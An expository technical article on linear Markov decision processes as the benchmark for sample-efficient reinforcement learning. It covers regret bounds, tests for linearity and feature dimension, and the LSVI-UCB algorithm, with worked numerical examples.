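# Linear Markov decision processes as the benchmark for sample-efficient reinforcement learning

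## The learning problem and how success is measured

A linear Markov decision process (linear MDP) models repeated decisions in which each action earns a reward and leads, partly by chance, to a new state. The rewards and next-state probabilities are linear functions of d known features, which are numbers describing the current state and action.

Theorists compare other models with the linear MDP because it is about the simplest setting in which a learner can face an enormous number of states and still provably succeed. It includes every problem with finitely many states and actions, so anyone can check a result for linear MDPs against the older theory of small problems. When each episode has a single step, it is the linear bandit, which statisticians understand well. When someone proposes a weaker assumption or a version with many players, the obvious question is how much worse its guarantee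 is than the one for linear MDPs, and why.

### Episodes, policies and values

*Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2019) uses the following setting for its result on linear MDPs. An agent plays K episodes of H steps each. At step h it observes a state s, picks an action a from A possible actions, collects a reward r_h(s,a) between 0 and 1, and moves to a next state s′ with probability P_h(s′|s,a). The process is Markov because this probability depends on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. Rewards and transition probabilities may differ from step to step, which changes the rates below by a factor of √H.

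A policy π assigns an action to each state at each step. Its value function V_h^π(s) is the expected total reward from step h to the end of the episode when the agent is in state s at step h and follows π. The action-value function Q_h^π(s,a) is the same expectation when the agent first takes action a and then follows π. Both lie between 0 and H.

The best achievable values, V* and Q*, satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

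Q*_h(s,a) = r_h(s,a) + E[V*_{h+1}(s′)], with V*_h(s) = max_a Q*_h(s,a) and V*_{H+1}(s) = 0.

The expectation is over the next state s′. An agent that knew r and P could compute Q* backwards from the last step, where it equals the reward, to the first. It would then act optimally by taking the action with the largest Q* at every step.

Suppose H = 2. In the starting state, one action gives a reward of 0.5 and leads to a state where the best remaining reward is 0.2. Another gives no immediate reward, but with probability 0.9 it leads to a state where the best remaining reward is 1, and otherwise to a state where it is 0. Q* is 0.7 for the first action and 0.9 for the second, so the second action is optimal despite its lower immediate reward.

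### Why the agent must explore

In reinforcement learning the agent does not know P, and how hard it is to learn depends on how the agent can gather data. Some theoretical work gives the agent a simulator, also called a generative model, which returns a sampled reward and next state for any state and action the agent chooses. Exploration is then not a problem, because querying every state-action pair equally often is as efficient as any other strategy. Without a simulator, the agent sees only the states it reaches through its own actions.

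The combination lock shows how slowly an agent can learn when it explores at random. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (Jin, Bubeck and colleagues, 2018) traces the example back at least to 1993. The agent starts each episode in a special state. For the first H/2 steps, exactly one action keeps it there, and any other action sends it away for the rest of the episode. Only an agent still in the special state in the second half can earn any reward. Q-learning keeps a table of estimated Q-values and adjusts an entry after each visit. It commonly explores in an ε-greedy way, usually taking the action that looks best and occasionally a random one. If the table starts at zero, it stays at zero until the agent plays the right action H/2 times in a row, which has a probability of at most A^(−H/2) in any one episode. With 4 actions and 20 steps, the expected wait for the first reward is about a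 million episodes.

The standard solution is optimism. *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Azar, Osband and Munos, 2017) describes an agent that assigns each state and action the highest value the data plausibly allow, then acts as if those values were true. Poorly known actions therefore look attractive until the agent has tried them. In practice, the agent adds an exploration bonus to each estimate, and the bonus is larger where there is less data. Jin, Bubeck and coauthors proved that with such a bonus, the same table-based Q-learning needs only polynomially many episodes.

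### Regret and sample complexity

Regret is the total reward the agent gives up while learning:

Regret(K) = Σ_k [V*_1(s_k) − V_1^{π_k}(s_k)],

where s_k is the starting state of episode k and π_k the policy the agent plays in it. Since no episode can pay more than H, regret never exceeds HK. An agent that always took the first action in the two-step example would lose 0.2 per episode, and its regret would grow in a straight line for ever. An agent that learns has regret growing more slowly than K, typically like √K. Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, contrast this with classical statistics, which usually judges a method by a likelihood-based measure of risk and not by what it costs to gather the data.

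Sample complexity, the other common measure, is the number of episodes the agent needs before it can output a policy within ε of optimal. A regret bound implies a bound on sample complexity. Suppose every episode starts in the same state and regret over K episodes is at most C√K. If the agent picks one of the K policies it played uniformly at random, that policy's expected shortfall from optimal is at most C/√K. The shortfall is never negative, so by Markov's inequality it is at most 3C/√K with probability at least two thirds. Setting 3C/√K = ε shows that K = 9C²/ε² episodes are enough.

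Converting a sample complexity guarantee into a regret bound gives a weaker rate in K. An agent with only a sample complexity guarantee of C²/ε² can spend C²/ε² episodes finding an ε-optimal policy and then play it in all remaining episodes. Its regret is at most about HC²/ε² + εK, and even with the best choice of ε this bound grows like K^(2/3). A √K regret bound is therefore the stronger result, and most of the literature on linear MDPs reports bounds of this kind.

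### The tabular rate, and its limit

Tabular problems have a finite number of states S and actions A, and the learner keeps a separate estimate for each state-action pair. The theory of these problems is essentially complete, and the best possible regret is known to be of order √(H³SAK).

*Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (Darwiche Domingues, Ménard and colleagues, 2020) gave the first full proof of the lower bound for transitions that vary by step. In its hard problem, the agent begins in a waiting state, chooses when to leave, walks down a tree of states to a leaf and picks an action there. Every choice leads with probability one half to a state that gives a reward of 1 per step through the later part of the episode, except for one combination of departure time, leaf and action, which has a slightly higher probability. There are about HSA combinations to tell apart. For n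 options with rewards between 0 and 1, regret over K rounds must be at least of order √(nK) in the worst case. Here n is about HSA and the total rewards are of order H, which gives H√(HSAK) = √(H³SAK).

UCBVI, by Azar and coauthors, was the first algorithm to match that lower bound, but only after a long burn-in. In *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) put this burn-in at about S³AH³ episodes when transitions vary by step, which is ten billion for 100 states, 10 actions and 10 steps. Their algorithm has regret of order min{√(SAH³K), HK} for every K ≥ 1, and hence a sample complexity of SAH³/ε² episodes. The upper and lower bounds now agree up to constants and logarithmic factors, so later work can improve only those.

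Readers who compare papers should watch the letter T. Many papers count total steps, T = KH, and some use T for the number of episodes. Whether the transitions may change from step to step also matters, because if they are the same throughout, data from all H steps can be pooled and a factor of √H disappears. The same problem therefore turns up under several formulas:

| Work | Rate as printed | What T counts | Transitions | Rate in K |
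|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues, 2018 (lower bound) | √(H²SAT) | steps | vary by step | √(H³SAK) |
| Darwiche Domingues and colleagues | √(H³SAT) | episodes | vary by step | √(H³SAK) |
| Azar and colleagues | √(HSAT) | steps | same at every step | √(H²SAK) |
| Zhang and colleagues | √(SAH³K) | not used | vary by step | √(H³SAK) |

Rates from here on are in K, with transitions that may vary by step.

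The tabular rate is useless for large problems. If the state is a black-and-white image of 20 by 20 pixels, S is 2^400, roughly 10^120. The lower bound holds for every algorithm, and as long as K is below SAH it is of order HK, the same order as the regret of an agent that never learns. To do better, the agent needs to know more about the problem.

### Function approximation and the linear bandit

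The usual extra knowledge is that similar states and actions have similar values. Function approximation uses this assumption by replacing the table with a formula that has few parameters. In the linear case, a known feature map φ turns each state and action into a vector of d numbers, and the learner estimates Q as φ(s,a)ᵀw, with only d unknown weights at each step. A single observation then informs the estimate for every pair with overlapping features, which is important in large problems because the agent never gets near most states. But if the true Q is not linear in φ, the estimate has an error that no amount of data can remove.

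The linear bandit is the case H = 1. The agent picks an action with feature vector φ and sees a reward equal to φᵀθ plus noise, where θ is unknown, and the round ends. There are no later states to worry about. To estimate θ the agent uses ridge regression, which is least squares with a small penalty λ on large weights:

θ̂ = Λ⁻¹ Σ φ_τ r_τ, where Λ = λI + Σ φ_τ φ_τᵀ.

The sums run over past rounds τ, so the matrix Λ is a record of the directions the agent has tried and how often. Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011), in *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes*, proved that with high probability, for all rounds and all φ at once,

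|φᵀθ̂ − φᵀθ| ≤ β √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ),

with β of order √d up to logarithms. The bound holds even though the agent chose each action in the light of earlier rewards, which breaks the independence that textbook confidence intervals rely on.

The quantity √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) appears in nearly every algorithm for linear MDPs. Jin, Wang and coauthors interpret its inverse square, m = 1/(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), as the effective number of samples the agent has seen in direction φ, so the uncertainty in that direction is 1/√m. Suppose d = 2, λ = 1, and the agent has tried the direction (1,0) 99 times and (0,1) three times. Then Λ has 100 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the uncertainty is 0.1 in the first direction and 0.5 in the second. In the diagonal direction (1,1)/√2, which the agent has never tried, the uncertainty is √0.13, or about 0.36, which corresponds to nearly eight effective samples. In the tabular case,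 each state-action pair has its own coordinate, and m is the number of visits plus λ.

Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, give a Bayesian interpretation of the same expression as the standard deviation of the predicted payoff. Their algorithm, LinUCB, shows each user the article for which the predicted payoff plus a multiple of this standard deviation is highest. On a log of more than 33 million events from Yahoo's front page, LinUCB earned 12.5% more clicks than a standard bandit method that ignored features.

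An optimistic agent has regret of order d√K in linear bandits, ignoring logarithmic factors. It picks the action with the largest φᵀθ̂ + β√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ). That value is at least the best action's true reward, so the shortfall in each round is at most 2β times the chosen action's uncertainty, √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ). Each choice also adds to Λ and shrinks the uncertainty in its own direction, so the squared uncertainties, capped at 1, sum to at most about 2d log K over K rounds. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the uncertainties themselves sum to at most about √(K · d log K), and multiplying by β ≈ √d gives d√K. This bound does not depend on the number of actions. A lower bound of the same order holds when there are very many actions, so the rate cannot be improved in that case.

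### From linear bandits to linear MDPs

When there is more than one step, an action also affects which states the agent sees next. Jin, Wang and coauthors point out that naively applying bandit algorithms to linear MDPs gives regret exponential in H. They credit the linear MDP model to Bradtke and Barto, who studied least-squares methods for estimating values in 1996, and to Melo and Ribeiro, who analysed Q-learning with linear functions in 2007. Neither work showed that a polynomial number of samples is enough.

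In *Sample-Optimal Parametric Q-Learning Using Linearly Additive Features*, Yang and Wang (2019) gave a method for an agent with a simulator that finds an ε-optimal policy from about d/((1−γ)³ε²) sampled transitions, and they proved a matching lower bound. The tabular count has SA in place of d. Episodes in their setting never end, and a discount factor γ below 1 shrinks later rewards, so 1/(1−γ) roughly corresponds to H. The optimal rate requires the extra assumption that the features of a small set of "anchor" pairs, suitably averaged, reproduce those of every other pair. The agent learns a good policy without learning the transition model, which has S × d unknown numbers, far too many to estimate when S is huge.

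Later in 2019 Jin and colleagues removed the need for a simulator. Their algorithm, LSVI-UCB, runs ridge regression backwards through the H steps with a bonus proportional to √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ). Its regret is of order √(d³H⁴K), with no dependence on S or A, which by the conversion above gives d³H⁴/ε² episodes. (Their paper gives d³H³/ε², which drops a factor of H.) *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Markov Decision Processes* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) improved the regret to d√(H³K) with an efficient algorithm. For large K, this rate matches the lower bound up to logarithms.

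## Checking whether a problem is a linear MDP

The regret bounds for linear MDPs apply only when both the rewards and the transition probabilities are linear in the features. The condition on rewards is the same as in a linear bandit. The condition on transitions is much stronger, and it usually determines whether a problem is a linear MDP.

### The definition

An MDP is linear with feature map φ if at every step h there are d measures over the states, μ_h = (μ_h⁽¹⁾, …, μ_h⁽ᵈ⁾), and a vector θ_h of d numbers, such that for every state s and action a

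P_h(·|s,a) = ⟨φ(s,a), μ_h(·)⟩ and r_h(s,a) = ⟨φ(s,a), θ_h⟩.

Here ⟨u,v⟩ is the inner product uᵀv. With finitely many states, the probability of moving to s′ is φ₁(s,a)μ_h⁽¹⁾(s′) + … + φ_d(s,a)μ_h⁽ᵈ⁾(s′). The learner knows φ but not μ_h or θ_h. The components of μ_h may be signed measures, which can put negative weight on some states, as long as their combination is a probability distribution for every state-action pair.

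Unlike most linear models, which have few parameters, a linear MDP has S × d unknown transition values per step, and infinitely many when the state space is infinite. Jin and colleagues contrast this with the linear quadratic regulator, a standard control problem in which a finite matrix completely determines the transitions. In a linear MDP with infinitely many states, no algorithm can learn P_h itself accurately from a finite number of samples.

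The learner does not have to. For any function V of the next state,

E[V(s′)] = ⟨φ(s,a), w(V)⟩, where w(V) = ∫ V(s′) dμ_h(s′).

μ_h affects this expectation only through the d entries of w(V), which the learner can estimate by regression. *A Computationally Efficient Algorithm for Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Linear MDPs* (2025) relies on the same property for problems that never end.

### Tabular problems and mixtures

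Every tabular problem is a linear MDP. With d = SA, each state-action pair gets its own coordinate, and φ(s,a) is the vector with a 1 in that coordinate and 0 elsewhere. The (s,a) component of μ_h is then the distribution P_h(·|s,a), and the matching entry of θ_h is the reward. This representation doesn't make learning easier, because the learner still has a separate unknown distribution for each pair.

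In the other standard case, which is more useful, the entries of φ(s,a) are nonnegative and sum to 1, so the features lie in the simplex. Each μ_h⁽ⁱ⁾ can then be any probability distribution over states, and P_h(·|s,a) is a mixture of these d distributions with the features as weights. One can think of d typical situations, each with its own consequences, and of φ(s,a) as the degree to which taking a in s amounts to each of them. Some recent work, such as *Policy Regularized Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes with Linear Function Approximation* (2025), assumes this form.

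A small mixture problem has three states (1, 2 and 3), two actions (a and b) and H = 2 steps, with the same transitions and rewards at both steps. The features have d = 2:

φ(1,a) = φ(2,b) = (1, 0), φ(1,b) = φ(3,a) = (0, 1), φ(2,a) = φ(3,b) = (½, ½).

The measures are μ⁽¹⁾ = (0.8, 0.2, 0) and μ⁽²⁾ = (0, 0.5, 0.5), where the three numbers are the probabilities of states 1, 2 and 3. The reward vector is θ = (1, 0), so the reward is the first feature. Multiplying out gives the whole problem:

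| State and action | φ | Reward | Probability of next state 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, a | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.8, 0.2, 0 |
| 1, b | (0, 1) | 0 | 0, 0.5, 0.5 |
| 2, a | (½, ½) | 0.5 | 0.4, 0.35, 0.25 |
| 2, b | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.8, 0.2, 0 |
| 3, a | (0, 1) | 0 | 0, 0.5, 0.5 |
| 3, b | (½, ½) | 0.5 | 0.4, 0.35, 0.25 |

This example also shows how to check linearity when the transitions are known or can be estimated. The pairs (1,a) and (1,b) have independent features, so their two rows determine μ and θ. The other four rows must then follow from μ and θ. Taking b in state 2 must give the same transition probabilities and expected reward as taking a in state 1, because the features are equal, and the row for (2,a) must be the average of the first two. If action a in state 2 always led to state 1, the problem would still be a three-state MDP, but it would not be linear in these features.

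### Why Q is linear for every policy

The definition makes the action-value function of every policy linear in φ. Fix a policy π. By the Bellman equation,

Q_h^π(s,a) = r_h(s,a) + E[V_{h+1}^π(s′)] = ⟨φ(s,a), θ_h⟩ + ⟨φ(s,a), ∫ V_{h+1}^π dμ_h⟩,

so Q_h^π(s,a) = ⟨φ(s,a), w_h^π⟩ with w_h^π = θ_h + ∫ V_{h+1}^π dμ_h. That is the whole proof. It never uses the shape of V_{h+1}^π, which can be as irregular as it likes, because averaging over the next state makes it linear again. The same argument covers the optimal policy. Wei, Jafarnia-Jahromi and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Infinite-horizon Average-reward MDPs with Linear Function Approximation*, proved the corresponding fact for problems that never end and in which the agent cares about its long-run average reward.

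In the three-state problem, Q* at step 2 equals the reward, so the optimal weights there are θ = (1, 0). The optimal values at step 2 are 1 in state 1 (action a), 1 in state 2 (action b) and 0.5 in state 3 (action b). Averaging these values gives 0.8 + 0.2 = 1 under μ⁽¹⁾ and 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 under μ⁽²⁾. Adding θ to (1, 0.75) gives the optimal weights at step 1, (2, 0.75). Q* at step 1 is therefore 2 for state-action pairs with features (1, 0), 0.75 for those with (0, 1), and 1.375 for those with (½, ½). The best first action is a in state 1 and b in the other two states.

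A bad policy has linear values too. An agent that always plays action a gets 1, 0.5 and 0 at step 2 in the three states, which gives weights of (1.9, 0.25) at step 1. In state 1 its expected total is 1.9 instead of 2, because it will choose badly if it moves to state 2.

The optimal action in a linear MDP is the one with the largest ⟨φ(s,a), w⟩. This action can change abruptly from one state to the next, so the policy need not be linear even though the action values are.

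### The near-converse

Jin and colleagues proved that requiring linear Q-functions for all policies, in the sense that matters for value iteration, leaves little room for nonlinear transitions. For a policy π, the Bellman backup of a function Q is r_h(s,a) + E[Q(s′, π(s′))]. Suppose there are finitely many states, and every state has at least two actions with different features. If the backup turns every linear Q into a linear function for every policy π, then the transition probabilities must be linear in φ (Proposition 5.1).

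The proof isolates one next state at a time. Pick a state x and two actions there with different features, and choose weights w₀ for which the two actions' values differ by exactly 1. Take two policies that agree everywhere except at x, where one plays the first action and the other plays the second. Back up the same linear function Q₀ = ⟨φ, w₀⟩ under both policies and subtract. The rewards cancel, and so does every next state other than x, which leaves exactly P_h(x|s,a). Both backups are linear in φ, so their difference is linear too. Repeating this for each x gives μ_h state by state. (Backing up Q = 0 gives r_h, so the rewards must be linear as well.)

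In the three-state problem, take x = 2 and w₀ = (2, 0). In state 2, action b then has value 2 and action a has value 1. The difference between the two backups is 0.2φ₁ + 0.5φ₂. This is the probability of moving to state 2, so the entries in the middle column of μ are 0.2 and 0.5.

The proof depends on the condition on actions. If all the actions in a state have the same features, changing the policy there never changes the value a linear Q gives that state, so the proof gives no information about how likely the agent is to reach it. Requiring the backup to be linear for every policy and every linear function is also strict. An algorithm encounters only some value functions, and Jin and colleagues note that their own proof needs linearity only for those.

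### What the features must satisfy

The features cannot be arbitrary, because P_h(·|s,a) has to be a probability distribution. Probabilities sum to 1 and are never negative, so for every pair (s,a) and every measurable set B of states (with finitely many states, every subset),

⟨φ(s,a), μ_h(S)⟩ = 1 and ⟨φ(s,a), μ_h(B)⟩ ≥ 0,

where μ_h(S) is the vector of total masses of the d measures. Jin and colleagues state this as Proposition A.1. The first condition puts all the feature vectors on a single hyperplane, a flat surface of dimension d − 1 that misses the origin. In the three-state problem μ(S) = (1, 1), and the hyperplane is the line on which the two coordinates sum to 1.

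This means that no state-action pair can have the zero vector as its features, and two pairs cannot have features φ and 2φ. With d = 1, every pair has the same feature, so every action in every state has the same consequences. In a linear bandit the features can fill a whole ball, so hard bandit problems do not automatically carry over to linear MDPs with two or more steps. Adding a coordinate that always equals 1 puts any feature map on a hyperplane and raises the dimension by one, but it does not make the transitions linear.

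### The normalisation

Regret bounds in d also require a fixed scale for φ, μ_h and θ_h, since multiplying φ by 100 and dividing the other two by 100 describes the same problem. Jin and colleagues assume that ‖φ(s,a)‖ ≤ 1 for every pair and that ‖μ_h(S)‖ and ‖θ_h‖ are at most √d. They use the bound on μ_h to show that the weights of any policy have norm at most 2H√d. The regret proof needs a limit like this because ridge regression pulls its estimates towards zero, which causes more error when the true weights are large.

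The argument is sound for non-negative measures, because if V lies between 0 and H, its integral is at most H times the total mass. With signed measures, positive and negative parts can cancel in the total, so the integral can be much larger than this bound. For example, take two states and features φ = (0.8, x), with x between −0.005 and 0.005. Let μ be (0.625, 100) on state 1 and (0.625, −100) on state 2. The probability of state 1 is then 0.5 + 100x, which is a valid probability, and μ(S) = (1.25, 0) has length below √2. But if V is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 2, the weight vector w(V) is (0.625, 100). Its length is about 100, although the normalisation was supposed to keep it below √2.

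Later papers therefore bound more than the total. *Understanding Gap-Dependent Regret for Optimism-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Zhang, Zheng and Xue, 2026) requires ‖μ_h(B)‖ ≤ √d for every measurable set B of states, which the two-state example violates for B = {1}. *Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* (2026), which studies the harder case of unknown features, requires ‖∫ f dμ_h‖ ≤ √d for every function f with values between 0 and 1. The two conditions are equivalent because the indicator of a set is such a function, and any such f is the average of the indicators of the sets {f > t} as t runs from 0 to 1. Scaling by H then gives ‖∫ V dμ_h‖ ≤ H√d for every value function V.

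Jin and colleagues stated without proof that their normalisation loses no generality. Wei and colleagues proved it for features that are bounded and span all d dimensions. They showed that some invertible matrix A, depending only on the features, gives new features Aφ of length at most 1, and that every linear function of these with absolute value at most F has a weight vector of length at most √d·F. The matrix A maps the smallest ellipsoid around the origin that contains all the feature vectors and their negatives onto the unit ball. By a classical theorem on such ellipsoids, there are points u_i where the new features, or their negatives, touch the ball, and weights c_i ≥ 0 with sum d, for which Σ c_i u_i u_iᵀ is the identity matrix. If z is the weight vector of a linear function with absolute value at most F on the new features, then ‖z‖² = Σ c_i ⟨u_i, z⟩² ≤ dF².

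Wei and colleagues apply this to the total mass, using the fact that ⟨φ(s,a), μ_h(S)⟩ = 1 for every s and a. The same matrix also gives the stronger condition, because P_h(B|s,a) = ⟨φ(s,a), μ_h(B)⟩ is linear in the features and lies between 0 and 1 for every B. In the two-state example, the right change of scale multiplies the first coordinate of φ by about 0.88 and the second by about 141, and the vector μ({1}) becomes (0.71, 0.71), with length 1.

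The normalisation is harmless when someone knows the feature map and can rescale it, but it is an obstacle when a neural network has to learn φ and μ_h. *Making Linear MDPs Practical via Contrastive Representation Learning* (2022) points out that there is no practical way to guarantee or even check the condition in that case.

### How large d has to be

With d = SA the definition always holds, so the useful question about a problem is whether it holds with a small d. Lee and Oh (2024), in *Demystifying Linear MDPs and Novel Dynamics Aggregation Framework*, gave a simple test. Let U be the largest number of states that any one action in any one state can lead to in a single step. For a problem with S states, each of which the agent can enter from somewhere, they proved that

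d ≥ ⌊S/U⌋,

where ⌊·⌋ means rounding down.

The argument bounds the rank of P_h, viewed as a matrix with one row for each state-action pair and one column for each next state. In a linear MDP, P_h is the product of a matrix with d columns (the features) and a matrix with d rows (the measures), so its rank, the number of linearly independent rows, is at most d. We can find independent rows by choosing them one at a time. Each row is positive in at most U columns, so k rows have positive entries in at most kU columns. If some column is zero in all the rows chosen so far, we add the row of a state-action pair that leads to that state. The new row is positive where the earlier ones are zero, so it is independent of them. This gives at least ⌊S/U⌋ independent rows, and therefore d ≥ ⌊S/U⌋.

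The lower bound S/U can be far below the true rank. In the three-state problem U = 3, so the bound only requires d ≥ 1, while the table has rank 2. Lee and Oh illustrate their proof with nine states, one action and U = 3, which gives d ≥ 3, but their table has rank 8. In RiverSwim, a standard test problem where an agent swims along a chain of states against a current, U is again 3. With 100 states the bound gives 33, and the true rank is 100. Anyone who knows the transition table for a step can compute the smallest possible d for that step directly, as the rank of the table with the rewards attached as an extra column. S/U has the advantage of requiring only a list of which moves are possible, without their probabilities.

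In a gridworld, where the agent can move to one of four neighbouring squares or stay put, U is at most 5 and d ≥ ⌊S/5⌋. If the moves are deterministic, U = 1 and d = S, because different next states give independent rows. d can also be large when the state has to record history. *Linear Bandits under Exact Sliding-Window Constraints* (2026) considers a bandit whose constraints apply to every window of w rounds, so the state must include the recent choices. With m options in each round, an exact linear MDP needs at least m^(w−1) features. Ten options and a window of four rounds require at least 1,000, even though the state changes in a completely known way and the reward may depend on only a few features. A large d can therefore reflect a poor fit between the problem and the model rather than a hard problem.

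Lee and Oh's most striking example is the board game Go. They put its state space at about 10^400 and U below 19² = 361, and conclude that d is at least about 2.5 × 10^397. The state count is wrong if a state is a board position. Each of the 361 points is empty, black or white, so there are at most 3^361 positions, which MathWorld gives as about 1.74 × 10^172. Tromp and Farnebäck (2016), in *Combinatorics of Go*, computed the exact number of legal positions, about 2.08 × 10^170, and showed that play can reach all of them from the empty board. The corrected bound is d ≥ 5.8 × 10^167, which is smaller by a factor of about 10^230 but still enormous. Go also forbids repeating an earlier position, so a complete state would have to include the history of the game, and the count would be larger.

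For infinite state spaces with finite U, d must be infinite. This covers every deterministic problem in which the agent can reach infinitely many states, such as an idealised noise-free robot arm. When noise spreads the next state over a region, Lee and Oh compare volumes instead of counts. For states in p-dimensional space, they state that d > 2^p · Vol(S)/Vol(U) − 1, where Vol(U) is the largest volume the agent can reach in one step. The factor 2^p cannot be right. If every action leads to a uniformly random point of the space, the two volumes are equal and one feature is enough, but the formula gives d > 1. Their derivation inverts a ratio of volumes, and the factor should be 2^(−p). Applying the covering argument from the finite case directly to volumes gives d ≥ Vol(S)/Vol(U) if every region of positive volume is reachable from somewhere. The corrected bounds still imply that a robot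 that moves only a little at each step needs a very large d.

### What the bound means in practice

None of this contradicts the regret theorems, as Lee and Oh say. Their result is about which problems have a small d, and so how often a regret bound that doesn't depend on S is an advantage.

For large K, treating a finite problem as a linear MDP changes the best rate from the tabular √(SAH³K) to d√(H³K), which is an improvement only if d is below √(SA). Since d is at least about S/U, U must be above about √(S/A). A gridworld of 100 by 100 squares with five actions has S = 10,000, so U would have to exceed about 45, but it is 5. There d is at least about 2,000 and √(SA) is about 224, so the linear MDP guarantee is at least about nine times worse than the tabular one.

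The problems that pass this test are those in which one action can lead to almost any state. If visitors to a news site arrive independently of what the previous visitor saw, and the state is the current visitor, then every state-action pair has the same next-state distribution and one feature is enough to represent the transitions. More generally, the mixture form with a small d suits problems where chance or other people largely determine the next state and the agent's action only changes the probabilities of a few broad outcomes. Lee and Oh argue that such problems are rare and that most real environments have small U. They give examples from games, navigation and robot control rather than a survey, but these areas cover much of what people use reinforcement learning for.

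Their own remedy exploits repetition. They divide the states into blocks, map blocks with the same dynamics onto one shared copy, and learn the transitions once per copy. The learner must have this mapping in advance. With N distinct blocks whose features have dimension d_ψ, the regret is of order √(d_ψ³H⁴NK), plus a term for errors in the mapping. For RiverSwim with 100 states, d_ψ and N are both 3, so the bound is 9√(H⁴K), against 1000√(H⁴K) for LSVI-UCB with d = 100. LSVI-UCB is a weak comparison here, because the tabular rate, with SA = 200, is about 14√(H³K), which is smaller than 9√(H⁴K) once H is at least 3. In experiments on chains of 8 to 20 states, their algorithm learned faster than four function-approximation methods as the repetition increased, but it was not compared with a plain tabular method.

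Another possible answer is to allow d to be infinite. *Optimal Data Acquisition for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that linear features in infinite-dimensional spaces, like those used in kernel methods, can represent a broad class of smooth functions. But a guarantee of d√(H³K) is then infinite, and a useful one has to depend on how many directions in the feature space matter for the data at hand. Lee and Oh's bound also applies only to exact representations. A full-rank table can still be close to a low-rank one, and Jin and colleagues showed that LSVI-UCB still works when the MDP is close to linear, with some extra regret in every episode.

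## Running optimistic value iteration (LSVI-UCB)

To run LSVI-UCB, the agent needs only the feature map φ and two constants, λ and β. Every episode starts with a backward pass through the H steps, in which the agent computes optimistic estimates of Q* from all its past data. It then plays the episode in a forward pass.

### The two passes

At the start of episode k the agent has k − 1 past episodes on record. Let φ_τ, r_τ and s′_τ be the features, reward and next state it recorded at step h of episode τ, and let Q_{H+1} be 0 everywhere. In the backward pass of Jin and colleagues, the agent does three things for each h = H, H − 1, …, 1:

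1. Build the matrix Λ_h = λI + Σ φ_τ φ_τᵀ.
2. Compute the weights w_h = Λ_h⁻¹ Σ φ_τ [r_τ + max_a Q_{h+1}(s′_τ, a)].
3. Define Q_h(s,a) = min{φ(s,a)ᵀw_h + β√(φ(s,a)ᵀΛ_h⁻¹φ(s,a)), H}.

In the forward pass, at each step h = 1, …, H, LSVI-UCB takes the action with the largest Q_h in the current state and records the reward and the next state.

The weights w_h come from the same ridge regression as in a linear bandit, and at step H the target is also the same, namely the reward. At earlier steps the target is the reward plus the maximum over actions of Q_{h+1} at the next state, which the agent has just computed. The agent recomputes Q_{h+1} every episode, so a transition from episode 5 has a new target in episode 500. The transition is still valid evidence, because the next-state probabilities depend on the state and action, not on the policy the agent was following.

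The agent stores w_h and Λ_h⁻¹ instead of a table of Q_h values, and computes Q_h only in states it has visited, so its memory and computation don't depend on the number of states. In the first episode there are no data, so w_h is 0 and the bonus alone determines Q_h.

Jin and colleagues proved their √(d³H⁴K) regret bound for λ = 1 and β = c·dH√log(2dT/p), where T = KH, p is the probability that the guarantee fails, and c is an unspecified constant. With this β, the bonus exceeds the regression error at every state and action with high probability. Belomestny and colleagues give the same algorithm and settings in their 2026 survey, although newer algorithms have better rates.

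### Running time and memory

The agent can use the Sherman–Morrison formula to update the inverse of Λ_h for each new feature vector in about d² operations, instead of inverting Λ_h from scratch in each episode. Computing the regression targets takes most of the time, because the agent has to evaluate a bonus for each past next state and each of the A actions, and each bonus takes another d² operations. That makes d²AK operations per step, and O(d²AKT) in total.

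Since T = KH, the running time grows with the square of the number of episodes. With d = 10, A = 4, H = 10 and K = 10,000, it takes on the order of 4 × 10¹¹ operations, which a laptop can do in minutes. A million episodes would take 10,000 times as long. The running time also depends on the number of actions, although the regret bound doesn't, because the agent finds the maximum by trying every action.

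LSVI-UCB uses O(d²H + dAT) memory. The first term is for the H matrices, and the second is for the features of every action in every visited state, which the agent needs to recompute the maxima. In the same example, the matrices take about 1,000 numbers and the features about four million.

### One update by hand

Take the three-state problem with H = 2, and suppose the agent has played three episodes. All three started in state 1 with action a. Twice the agent stayed in state 1, took a again and got a reward of 1. Once it moved to state 2, took a and got 0.5. The features on record at step 2 are therefore (1,0), (1,0) and (½,½). With λ = 1,

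Λ₂ = [[3.25, 0.25], [0.25, 1.25]] and Λ₂⁻¹ = [[0.3125, −0.0625], [−0.0625, 0.8125]].

The sum of features times rewards is (2.25, 0.25), which gives w₂ = (0.6875, 0.0625). Ordinary least squares would recover the true weights, (1, 0), exactly from these data, but the ridge penalty pulls the estimate towards zero.

The uncertainty √(φᵀΛ₂⁻¹φ) is 0.559 in the direction (1,0) and 0.901 in the direction (0,1). The agent has never tried a pair with features (0,1), and without any data the uncertainty would be 1. The one observation at (½,½) accounts for the difference. In state 1, action a has features (1,0) and action b has (0,1), so the agent compares these values:

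| State 1, step 2 | Action a | Action b |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate φᵀw₂ | 0.69 | 0.06 |
| Uncertainty | 0.559 | 0.901 |
| Q₂ with β = 1 | 1.25 | 0.96 |
| Q₂ with β = 2 | 1.81 | 1.87 |
| True value | 1 | 0 |

The agent takes a with β = 1 and the less-tried b with β = 2. The choice changes at β ≈ 1.83. With β = 2, it gives up a reward of 1 by taking b, but it needs to do so only once. After it observes a reward of 0 for b, the values of a and b become 1.80 and 1.37, and it goes back to a.

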